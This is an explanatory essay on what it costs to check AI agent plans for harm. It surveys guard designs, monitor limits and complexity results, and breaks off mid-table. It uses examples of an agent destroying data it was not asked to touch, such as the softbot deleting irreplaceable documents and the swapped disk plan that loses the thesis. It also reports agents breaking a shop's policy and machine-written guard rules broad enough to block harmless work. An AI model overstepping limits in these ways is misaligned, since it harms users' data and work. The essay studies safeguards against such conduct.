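# The runtime cost of checking agent plans for harmful consequences

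## What checking a plan for harm involves and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of those actions have side effects that the user did not ask for and would not accept. Developers therefore add checks on an agent's intended actions before it carries them out. These checks take time, may need a second AI model, and sometimes stop work that would have done no damage. Some are estimated to take microseconds per action, while others involve problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Much of this variation arises because the word "check" covers several quite different computations.

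Concern that an agent's plan could cause harm predates language models. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot ordered to bring disk use below 90%. It met the target by deleting irreplaceable documents without first backing them up to tape, which the order did not forbid.

### The planning task

Researchers in automated planning describe a job like this as a planning task. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, uses a version made up of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. Each variable takes one value from a finite list. A state gives a value to every variable, so it completely describes the modelled world at one moment. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can run, and effects, which set variables to new values. Some effects are conditional and happen only if a further condition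 holds at the time. The goal fixes the values of only some variables, and harm usually comes from the values that the others take.

Suppose the irreplaceable document is a thesis, stored with several large data files. Four variables are enough to describe the situation: disk use (initially 97%), the logs (plain or compressed), the cache (present or deleted), and the thesis (on disk only, on disk and tape, on tape only, or lost). The goal is disk use below 90%. Compressing the logs frees three percentage points, deleting the cache frees two, and deleting the thesis frees four, so the agent must do all three to reach the goal.

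Deleting the thesis has conditional effects. If a tape copy exists, the thesis remains only on tape; otherwise it is lost. Copying to tape is also conditional, because the command makes a copy only if the thesis is still on disk. If the thesis is gone, the command still runs but copies nothing and raises no error.

A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that an agent intends to carry out. Here is a plan for the disk, next to the same plan with its second and fourth actions swapped.

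| Step | Safe order | Disk use | Thesis | Swapped order | Disk use | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 97% | disk only | | 97% | disk only |
| 1 | compress logs | 94% | disk only | compress logs | 94% | disk only |
| 2 | copy thesis to tape | 94% | disk and tape | delete thesis | 90% | lost |
| 3 | delete cache | 92% | disk and tape | delete cache | 88% | lost |
| 4 | delete thesis | 88% | tape only | copy thesis to tape | 88% | lost |

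Both plans contain the same four actions, every action can run when its turn comes, and both reach the goal, so a planner that checks only the goal has no basis for choosing between them. Order matters only for some pairs of actions, and checking a plan for harm includes finding out which ones. Swapping the log compression with the cache deletion, for example, would have changed nothing. A list of forbidden commands does not help much, because deleting the thesis is harmless in one plan and disastrous in the other, depending on the state in which the agent does it.

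### Agents that plan as they go

Weld and Etzioni made the standard assumptions of classical planning that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, only the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly predictable effects. Agents built on language models generally satisfy none of these assumptions, and they often have no plan to inspect.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The software around the model sends it the user's request with a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to call a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the call, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then picks its next call. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, possibly after hundreds of calls. One of the tools lets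 the model write down and update a plan, but the loop does not depend on it.

The agent also lacks an exact model of what its tools do. The main Codex tool accepts any shell command and is described only as running the command and returning the output, so the description does not distinguish listing a folder from erasing it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the supplier of a tool attach hints about whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches external systems. The hints are optional and many suppliers omit them, in which case the standard defaults to the most dangerous answer for each. The hints are also unverified, so a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The standard therefore requires the receiving software to distrust hints from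 any source it does not already trust.

When a language-model agent proposes to delete the thesis, the available evidence is the proposed command and the trace (the record of the agent's actions so far and their results). The safety of the deletion depends on whether the trace shows a tape copy and whether that copy finished. The agent's later actions may not exist yet, so a check that needs the whole plan must either guess it or make the agent commit to one in writing. Such a check also needs a model of the tools' effects, which somebody has to build and keep correct.

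A guard is a component outside the agent that inspects the agent's plan or actions and can block them. It decides either by applying written rules (a rule-based guard) or by using a learned model (a model-based guard). Both types enforce a harm constraint, which is a stated condition that a plan must not violate.

### Rules, causes and alternatives

People use "checking for harm" for three different questions about a plan, and a plan can pass on one while failing on another.

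A guard can check whether a plan breaks a rule. One such rule, close to an example in Weld and Etzioni, is that the agent must never delete a file with no copy on tape. The swapped plan breaks this rule at step 2, and the safe plan never does. To check this, the guard needs the rule, the plan and enough of the state to know what is on tape. It would not need the state for a cruder rule, such as a ban on deleting the thesis, but it would then reject the safe plan too.

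To decide whether a plan causes a harm, a checker must compare the plan's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. In a sub-plan test, it re-runs the plan in a model, leaving out some of the actions, and checks whether the harm still occurs. In the swapped plan, the thesis survives when the deletion is left out, so the plan caused the loss. Lindner and colleagues base their formal do-no-harm principle on this kind of comparison.

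To determine whether a less harmful plan was available, the checker has to consider everything else the agent could have done, as well as the plan itself. The swapped plan had a less harmful alternative, since the safe order results in the same disk use and keeps the thesis.

For the plain swapped plan, the answers to all three questions count against the agent, which may be why people confuse the questions. The answers differ if a scheduled script, which the agent does not control, empties the thesis folder immediately after step 3. (Lindner and colleagues include such outside events in their planning tasks.) The swapped plan still breaks the tape rule at step 2, but it no longer causes the loss by the sub-plan test, because whichever actions the checker leaves out, the script removes the thesis before the copy at step 4. A less harmful plan was still available, since copying the thesis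 first would have saved it. A plan can also cause harm without breaking a rule. For example, a rule that mentions only deletion allows the agent to overwrite the thesis with an empty file, which also destroys it.

Most people would blame an agent that could have saved the thesis but did not, which is a reason to consider alternative plans. But doing so gives a checker much more to examine. The tape rule needs only one pass through the plan. The sub-plan test has up to 2<sup>n</sup> versions of a plan with n actions to consider, which is 16 for the disk example and about a trillion for a plan of forty actions. The space of alternative plans is larger still, because it includes actions the agent never considered.

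### What "tractable" means

A problem with many candidates can still be easy, because a clever method may avoid looking at most of them. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the running time of the best method grows with the size of the input, here the written-out planning task and plan. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this as the accepted standard of feasibility, and it is the usual meaning of "tractable". Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 60, n<sup>2</sup> is 3,600, while 2<sup>60</sup> exceeds the age of the universe in seconds. These measures normally describe the worst case, meaning the slowest input of each size.

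NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It is easy to check the friendships in a given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

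In co-NP, the "no" answers have short proofs instead. An example is the question of whether the thesis is lost no matter which actions the agent skips. If the thesis survives under even one shorter plan, the answer is "no", and simulating that plan once confirms it. A "yes" has to hold for every selection of actions, and no general way to prove that briefly is known. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no polynomial-time method is known for any of them.

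PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP. Its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete, and one of them is deciding whether any plan leads from an initial state to a goal. One source of the difficulty is that the shortest successful plan can be exponentially long, so even writing it down may be infeasible. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it. Whether P (the polynomial-time problems) equals NP is also an open question.

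In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. Older descriptions of NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, often say that they probably need exponential time, which is now out of date for the best-known of them. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the method does not carry over to NP problems in general. The algorithm also does not make checking faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold an input that large.

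A hardness result doesn't rule out easy cases. Fortnow notes that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. Complexity classes therefore describe how hard a kind of question is, but only measurements can show how much computation a particular agent's checks take.

### Units of cost

The most common measurement is time per check, the delay between handing an action to a guard and getting a decision. Time per task covers the whole job, including every check and whatever the agent does after a guard blocks an action. Researchers often report either one as overhead, the time, tokens or money that checking adds to what the unguarded agent uses.

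Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by them. They matter mostly for model-based guards, where the bill depends on how much of the trace the guard reads. If each action adds 1,000 tokens to the trace, a guard that reads only the latest action reads 100,000 tokens over 100 actions, while one that rereads the full trace every time reads about five million. Bolin describes the same growth in the agent's own loop and reports that caching (reusing computation on text the model has already processed) makes the computation grow linearly instead. Caching works only when the same model receives exactly the same opening text, so a guard running on a different model needs its own cache.

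Checking can also cause lost work through false alarms and unfinished tasks. A false alarm occurs when the guard blocks a harmless plan or action. A task is unfinished when the agent never reaches its goal. Either can happen without the other. After a false alarm, the agent may find another route to its goal, using some more model calls. If the tape drive is broken, a guard correctly blocks the deletion of the thesis, but the disk stays at 92%, so the task is unfinished even though there was no false alarm.

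Per-check and per-task figures can be compared only when the number of checks per task is known. A guard that takes 10 milliseconds per action adds two seconds to a task of 200 actions. A verifier that takes two seconds to examine the whole plan once adds the same amount, although its time per check is 200 times longer. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the four-action disk plan has about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm, while a task of 100 actions has a 63% chance. Percentages of overhead also depend on the baseline, since two extra seconds are 10% of a twenty-second task but less than 0.1% of an hour-long one. A guard that stops many tasks early can lower the average time per task, which makes it look fast unless the number of unfinished tasks is also reported.

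### Inline and later checks

An inline check must finish before the action it inspects can run. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, much like the disk example, a user asks an agent to delete old files, and a dialog lists the files before the delete command runs. The action waits for as long as the check takes, including the minutes a person may need to notice the dialog. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard these confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines the agent to an environment where it can do limited damage. Plan verification shows before execution that every way the plan can unfold satisfies the constraints, so its whole delay comes at the start.

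A later check reads the trace after an action has run. It can work while the agent carries on, so it may add almost no waiting even with a slow, expensive model, though the tokens cost the same. But it can't prevent the action. That is acceptable when the agent compresses the logs, since it can uncompress them again, but it makes the check useless when the agent deletes a thesis with no second copy. Whether a check is later or inline depends on the action being checked. A guard that inspects the result of the tape copy is a later check on the copy, but if the agent has to wait for the guard's decision before deleting the thesis, it is an inline check on the deletion.

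## The case that checking is cheap: harm written as explicit rules

The guard's job is fairly easy when a developer has listed in advance what an agent must not do. The list may contain forbidden actions (never send mail from this account), forbidden conditions (the thesis must never be lost) or forbidden orderings (never delete before backing up). The guard only has to check whether the plan breaks a rule on the list, without considering causes or alternatives.

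### A single simulation

The guard can check a fixed sequence of actions with known effects in one simulation. It starts from the initial state, applies the first action, tests every rule against the result, and moves on to the next action. If applying an action takes at most *a* elementary operations and testing the rules takes at most *r*, checking a plan of *n* actions takes at most *n* × (*a* + *r*) operations, a bound that grows in proportion to the plan's length.

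These numbers are tiny for the disk example. In the safe plan, the four actions update variables seven times and test two conditions, one for the copy and one for the deletion. Checking the single rule that the thesis must never be lost adds four comparisons, for a total of 13 operations, not counting preconditions. The swapped plan needs only seven, because it breaks the rule at step 2 and the guard can stop there. A forty-action plan of the same kind would take about 130 operations.

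The formula assumes that each action's effects are already specified. If the action is an arbitrary shell command, working out its effects may take most of the computing time, and the formula doesn't count that time. The bound also covers one sequence at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to a plan that leaves the order of some steps open.

### Constraints that a planner can test quickly

Weld and Etzioni chose this kind of test after considering two more general ones. They could have given the agent a ranking of states from better to worse, but the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would examine every plan. They could also have described harm in a general logic of time and required the agent to prove each action harmless before taking it. They called that approach elegant but computationally intractable, without giving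 a proof. Instead, they restricted what a rule can express so that testing it takes little computation.

The main constraint, *dont-disturb*, takes a condition C and forbids the agent from making it false. Let W<sub>0</sub> be the initial state and W<sub>j</sub> the state after the j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every way of filling in the variables in C, C holds in W<sub>j</sub> if it held in W<sub>0</sub>. For the tape rule, C is the condition that f is on tape or still exists as a file, where f can be any file.

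Because of the comparison with W<sub>0</sub>, the agent is responsible only for damage it adds. If the rule is that others must not be able to read a user's files, and they can already read one, the agent need not fix it. The comparison also means that dont-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. By contrast, no algorithm can always decide whether a set of ordinary constraints on behaviour is consistent.

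The planner runs its test whenever it considers adding an action to the plan. For each effect E of the action and each constraint C, the function *violation* computes when E would break C. It returns "false" if there is no conflict, "true" if E always breaks C, and otherwise the condition under which it does. For example, deleting the thesis removes the file, so the tape rule then holds only if the thesis is on tape, and the function returns the condition "the thesis is not on tape".

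Each call takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. Here e is the number of elementary facts that the action's effects set, and c is the number of elementary facts in the constraint when it is written as a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". If the deletion has two effects (the thesis stops being a file and disk use falls), ec is 4 for the two-part tape rule. Rewriting a complicated rule in this form can make it much longer, but the developer only has to rewrite each rule once.

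The function is fast partly because it tolerates false alarms, though not missed threats. While an action still has a placeholder in it, such as "delete some file x", the function may report a threat that doesn't exist. The finished plans are still safe, but the planner may miss some acceptable ones. Weld and Etzioni believed that removing these false alarms would make the function take exponential time in the worst case.

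When the test finds a threat, the planner has four possible repairs.

| Repair | When it applies | What the planner does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action unchanged | Linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect happens only if a condition S holds | Adds the action, and a subgoal of making S false first | Linear in the size of S |
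| Evade | The effect breaks the rule only if some fact R holds | Adds the action, and a subgoal that ensures R is false afterwards | The time to work backwards through the action from "not R" |
| Refuse | Always | Drops the action and looks for another | Constant |

The planner can't disavow the deletion of the thesis, because the thesis exists at the start. It can't confront the threat either, because Weld and Etzioni describe the delete command's effect as unconditional. It must either evade the threat by archiving the file or refuse to delete it. In the disk example, the loss is a conditional effect of the command, so the planner would confront the threat. Evasion and confrontation both lead the planner to insert the same copy command.

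A second constraint, *restore*, lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up afterward. If C held in W<sub>0</sub>, it must hold again in the final state, unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them has to compress them again. A direct order from the user overrides restore but not dont-disturb. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds cleanup steps. If the actions are easy to reverse and the cleanup goals don't interfere with one another, the extra work grows linearly with the number of cleanup goals. But the first phase may pick an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, even though a tidier action was available. Planning again could then mean searching through every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni reported that this did not happen in the cases they investigated.

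None of this limits the time needed to *find* a safe plan. Refusing an action leaves the planner fewer options, which sometimes speeds up the search but may also make it go much deeper or never halt. Confronting and evading add subgoals. Weld and Etzioni observed that safe planning is still an ordinary planning problem, and ordinary planning is hard. A guard avoids this search because it only returns yes or no, but after a "no" the agent still has to find another route, which can take far longer than the check.

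### Rules about order and time

Dont-disturb can express "never delete before backing up" because the tape copy is part of the state. Other rules, such as "ask the user before the first deletion", depend on events that the state doesn't record. Linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules like these, extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "at some later point", "at some earlier point" and "until".

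Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo, in *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals*, proved that checking a plan against such a rule takes polynomial time. Their method simulates the plan once and records every fact at every step. It then checks whether each part of the rule is true at each step, starting with the smallest parts. Checking a part with a temporal operator may mean looking at all the other steps, so a plan of n actions takes about n<sup>2</sup> times the length of the rule in elementary operations. For 200 actions and a rule of ten symbols, that is about 400,000 operations, which a computer completes in a small fraction of a second. Finding a plan that satisfies the rule, however, is NP-complete even if the planner considers only plans of polynomial length, the same complexity as finding a plan for an ordinary goal.

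A guard can check rules that refer only to past events even faster. To track whether a backup has happened, it stores one bit and sets it when a backup succeeds. The next check then takes the same time however long the trace has become. In *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, Markey and Schnoebelen (2003) studied checking single runs as a separate problem, and later researchers found efficient ways to divide the work among many processors.

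These results hold for rules about what actually happens when the plan is carried out. Baral and colleagues also considered rules about what *could* happen, for example that a robot which strays from its path must always be able to return with one corrective action. If such rules are unrestricted, even checking a given plan is PSPACE-complete. Checking takes polynomial time again if the rule covers only alternatives that differ from the actual course at no more than a fixed number of moments, which is enough to express the robot's rule.

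Some guards compile a rule in advance into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as actions arrive. Checking an action then takes only one lookup, but the automaton can be enormous. Suppose the agent may delete any of 30 files, but only after backing up that file. The automaton needs a separate state for every combination of backed-up files, which comes to 2<sup>30</sup> states, or about a billion.

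Other rules need much larger automata. Suppose the agent reads a series of codes, each k bits long, and its final report must repeat one of them. The written rule grows in proportion to k, but the automaton must distinguish every set of codes the agent might have read, and there are 2<sup>2<sup>k</sup></sup> such sets. For k = 5 that is about four billion, and for k = 9 it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

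A guard that follows a single trace can avoid this exponential growth by storing the history it needs in variables. Thirty bits are enough for the thirty files, and a list of the codes read is enough for the report. Exponential growth is harder to avoid when a checker must cover every possible run of a system. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the running time for that case as the size of the system multiplied by an exponential in the length of the rule, and classify the problem as PSPACE-complete.

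### Which rules a step-by-step guard can enforce

Some rules are easy to check on a finished plan but impossible to enforce while the agent is still choosing its actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that see only the steps taken so far and can only stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules broken by an identifiable bad event. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must occur within a finite number of steps and be impossible to undo later. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A two-state automaton can enforce it by switching to the second state when the program reads a file and allowing no messages from then on.

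The tape rule is also a safety property, since the bad event is the deletion of a file with no copy. But a guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any wait that has lasted a finite time might still end. Schneider notes that the guarantee becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

Restore has the same problem. After the agent uncompresses a file, it can still compress it again later, so no single step is the violation. A checker that has the complete plan can check the final state, but a guard that checks one action at a time can't detect a violation at any step. A deadline of, say, ten actions would let the guard detect one, but it could then only stop the agent, which leaves the file uncompressed.

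Schneider's analysis also excludes rules that compare a run with other possible runs. For instance, whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what its output would have been if the secret had been different. Definitions of harm that depend on what would have happened otherwise require the same kind of comparison. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, but it will then stop some runs that the original rule would allow.

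Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that more powerful monitors, which can edit the stream of actions instead of only halting it, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor might hold back a payment until the seller has shipped the goods. But holding actions back is awkward with a language-model agent, because the agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

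### What rule-based guards cost in practice

The smallest measured delays are in microseconds. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed two "rails", pieces of code that run around every model call an agent makes. They ran each configuration 10,000 times with a mock model, so that a real model's response time would not hide the time added by the rails. A call took 12.4 microseconds on average without a rail and between 109 and 256 microseconds with one. At the 99th percentile, no configuration took much more than 400 microseconds. At 250 microseconds each, 200 calls would add 0.05 seconds to a task.

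One rail repairs failed tool calls, and the other uses text patterns to find and remove private data. Neither enforces a rule about harm, so the figures are best read as the time it takes to hook into the agent and scan some text, steps that most rule-based guards must take before they do anything else. The 256-microsecond figure also includes a repair by the mock model, and a real model would take far longer to do the repair.

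*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) measured a guard that enforces harm rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can trigger before an action, after a change of state or when the agent finishes. If all the conditions in the check are true, AgentSpec stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or has the agent's own model reconsider. A developer could enforce a cleanup requirement such as restore with a rule that runs a preset action when the agent finishes. A guard that can only halt the agent could not enforce that requirement.

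Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write and run code, and 1.11 milliseconds for agents that control a simulated household robot. Those agents ran for an average of 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively, so one evaluation took about 0.01% as long as a run. These timings exclude enforcement. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping the agent takes almost no time, asking the user takes as long as the user needs to respond, and having the agent reconsider requires another model call.

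The conditions are quick to check partly because they are shallow. One rule inspects source code for programs that fetch a page from a site outside an approved list and then output its contents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing how data flows through the program would be more accurate. It would presumably also be slower. Another condition flags destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files on Unix, but a script can delete a file without using `rm`.

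Rules about the order of actions can require a more complex checker. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard called Agent-C that enforces such rules. Its *Before* operator requires an earlier call to some tool, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls to occur in order. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only if it has already identified the user and the order belongs to that user. Agent-C checks ownership by reading the shop's records through functions that the tools' developers supply.

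Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the result to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas. Z3 checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules. This is harder than evaluating a finished trace because it requires searching possible futures, and for first-order logic in general, no algorithm finishes on every input. Kamath and colleagues therefore limit the solver to two minutes. Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 confirms that such a continuation exists, so a timeout can block a call that breaks no rule but can't let a violation through.

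Schneider's limit also applies to Agent-C. Suppose an After rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file, since the agent can still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can't make it close the file and only marks the run as having ended in error.

Kamath and colleagues timed whole tasks in simulated retail and airline customer service, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, an unguarded agent, and DynaGuard, which is a model-based guard. Conversations are shorter in the adversarial tasks, where a simulated user tries to get the agent to break the policy.

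| Agent | Average time, ordinary tasks | Average time, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 333 s | 28 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s |

On ordinary tasks, Agent-C took 44% longer than no guard, and almost as long as the guard that runs a second model. AgentSpec took 76 seconds longer than no guard, but its checks take 2.83 milliseconds each, so it would have needed about 27,000 of them per task to use up that time. Most of the extra time probably went on what the agent did differently, such as trying again after a blocked call or taking steps that the policy requires. The unguarded agent followed the retail policy in only 38% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been faster partly because it skipped steps like identifying the customer. Even instant checks would not remove the time those steps take.

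How much computation a retry takes also depends on access to the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this needs, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks. Agent-C discarded an average of 18 output tokens per call to the model with the first method and 257 with the second.

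In return, the agents never broke the encoded policy in any test. The design guarantees this result, since Agent-C enforced the same policy that Kamath and colleagues used for scoring. Agent-C did not reduce the useful work of the strongest models they tried. GPT-5 completed 73.6% of ordinary retail tasks within the policy with Agent-C and 71.0% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% with it and 76.5% without it. This measure excludes tasks completed by breaking the policy, which favours the agents using Agent-C.

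### Somebody has to write the rules

The main objection to all of these systems is that they only stop harms that somebody foresaw and wrote down. For example, no rule about deletion would stop an agent from overwriting the thesis. Weld and Etzioni left open whether constraints like dont-disturb are the right way to represent harm.

Supporters of rules can reply that one rule often covers many cases. Wang and colleagues needed only 25 rules for 750 risky coding scenarios, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 scenarios for the household robot. However, they wrote the coding rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test set. These results show that a few rules can be enough once the risks are known, but they don't show that people can anticipate those risks.

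Another reply is that language models can write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and the model's rules produced the same results as the handwritten ones. However, the shop's policy had already identified the harms, so the model only had to translate. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a looser task, writing rules from descriptions of risks and, for two of the three kinds of agent, some examples. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant, and one that made a car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres.

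Developers can also list what is allowed and block everything else. AgentSpec's handwritten pouring rule lists the objects that may get wet, so the robot won't pour water on a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops. It also won't water a plant that is missing from the list, so omissions cause false alarms rather than missed hazards.

I think the best reply is to write rules about outcomes instead of actions, like dont-disturb. A rule that the current text of the thesis must always exist somewhere, on disk or on tape, covers deletion, overwriting and any other way of destroying it. The developer has to know what is worth protecting but doesn't have to foresee how the agent might damage it. But the guard must then predict what each command will do to the file, which is often the hardest part when the agent has a general-purpose shell.

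## The case that checking is intractable: harm as what a plan causes or could have avoided

A rule that the thesis must survive applies no matter what causes the loss. If a scheduled script is about to empty the thesis folder anyway, the rule blocks any plan that fails to rescue the thesis, even one that only compresses the logs. A developer may instead want the guard to count only harm that the agent causes, or only harm that it could have prevented. The guard then has to compare the plan with other things the agent might have done. In 2019, Lindner and colleagues defined several such comparisons for planning tasks like the disk example and proved how hard each one is to compute.

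### Six moral principles for plans

They add a utility function to the planning task. It assigns a number to every action and every fact, where a fact is a variable paired with one of its values, such as "the thesis is lost". The developer chooses all the numbers, using negative ones for bad actions and facts. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action can count as neutral even if all its effects are bad, because some of the principles judge actions and others judge results.

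Under *deontology*, a plan passes if none of its actions has a negative value, whatever the consequences. If deleting the thesis has a negative value, both the safe order and the swapped one fail.

Under *utilitarianism*, only a plan's final state matters. The plan passes if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher value.

*Do-no-harm* uses the sub-plan test. A plan passes if every bad fact in its final state would still hold no matter which of its actions the agent had skipped.

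The *Asimovian principle*, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids harm through inaction. A plan fails if its final state contains a bad fact that some other plan would have avoided. The other plan may use any available action and need not reach the agent's goal. Since the other plan may be a sub-plan of the one being checked, every plan that satisfies this principle also satisfies do-no-harm.

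*Do-no-instrumental-harm* allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. To test whether a bad fact is a means, the checker removes the effect that produces it from some of the plan's actions, leaves those actions otherwise unchanged, and re-runs the plan. If part of the goal then fails, the bad fact was a means to it.

*Double effect* requires that the plan contain no bad action, at least one part of the goal be good, no part of the goal be bad, no bad fact be a means to the goal, and the final state have a positive value.

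Lindner and colleagues tried the principles on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, the bystander can stop the tram by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. They gave pushing the man a negative value and pulling the lever a value of zero.

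| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Complexity of the check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Pass | Fail | Polynomial time | The checker reads one number per action |
| Do-no-harm | Fail | Fail | co-NP-complete | It must rule out every selection of skipped actions |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Pass | Fail | co-NP-complete | It must rule out every selection of removed effects |
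| Double effect | Pass | Fail | co-NP-complete | It includes the previous test, and the other four conditions take polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | Pass | Pass | PSPACE-complete | It must rule out every plan that leads to a better state |
| Asimovian principle | Fail | Fail | PSPACE-complete | It must rule out every plan that avoids the harm |

Doing nothing also fails the Asimovian principle in both versions, because the bystander could have saved the five people who die. A guard that enforced the principle would therefore block every option.

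### Why do-no-harm needs every sub-plan

Lindner and colleagues' test has to consider leaving out parts of a plan. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would be much simpler, but it would miss some plans they count as harmful. Suppose the thesis has no tape copy, which counts as the harm, and the agent makes a copy and then wipes the tape. Doing nothing would also have left the thesis without a copy, so by the simpler comparison the agent did no damage. But the copy would still exist if the agent had skipped only the wipe, so Lindner and colleagues count the plan as harmful.

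Leaving out one action at a time is not enough either. If an agent deletes the thesis and later reformats the disk, the thesis survives only if the checker omits both actions. In larger plans, the checker may have to omit three or more actions together to detect the harm. It also can't just omit as many actions as possible, because some of them, such as the tape copy, may be what prevents the harm.

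By convention, if omitting one action makes a later action impossible, the checker skips the later action too and continues the re-run. Omitting an action can also change the conditional effects of later actions that still run, so the results of omitting two actions separately don't determine the result of omitting both.

Under this definition, many plans need no search. If the final state contains no bad fact, the plan passes after one simulation. If it contains a bad fact that would be absent if the agent did nothing, the plan fails after a second simulation, because the empty plan is one of the sub-plans. The checker has to search only when every bad fact in the final state would hold even if the agent did nothing, either because it held from the start or because something outside the agent's control brings it about. The second simulation is enough to catch the swapped disk plan. With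 the scheduled script added, the thesis is lost even if the agent does nothing, and a brute-force checker has to try all 16 selections.

The test for instrumental harm is combinatorial for a similar reason. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues considered a simpler definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, under which one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. A checker could apply this definition by reading through the plan without re-running it. But the definition gives the wrong answer when a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and it comes before serving Alice, so the definition counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's having tea. Re-running the plan without Bob's wish shows that the wish is not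 a means, because Alice still gets her tea.

An effect can occur more than once in a plan, so the checker has to re-run the plan with every possible selection of those occurrences removed. If an agent turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object, the checker must remove both sources of light to make the object invisible. If the agent presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, and only removing a single press changes the result. Lindner and colleagues constructed a plan that passes do-no-harm but fails do-no-instrumental-harm, so a guard that enforces both principles has to run both searches.

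### Turning a logic problem into a plan

The proof that checking do-no-harm is co-NP-complete has two parts. The first is short, because re-running a plan once with the right actions left out is enough to prove that it fails. In the second, Lindner and colleagues show that a fast checker could also solve 3-SAT quickly, by translating any 3-SAT formula into a plan that fails do-no-harm exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

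The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is small enough to work through. It is true when exactly one of x and y is true. Each of its two clauses has two parts, whereas those in 3-SAT have three. Formulas with two-part clauses are easy to solve by other means, so this example illustrates the translation and not the difficulty. The plan consists of six actions, in this order:

| Action | Effect |
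|---|---|
| X | Makes x true |
| Y | Makes y true |
| C1 | Makes c1 true if x is true or y is true |
| C2 | Makes c2 true if x is false or y is false |
| G | Achieves the goal and, if c1 and c2 are both true, makes b true |
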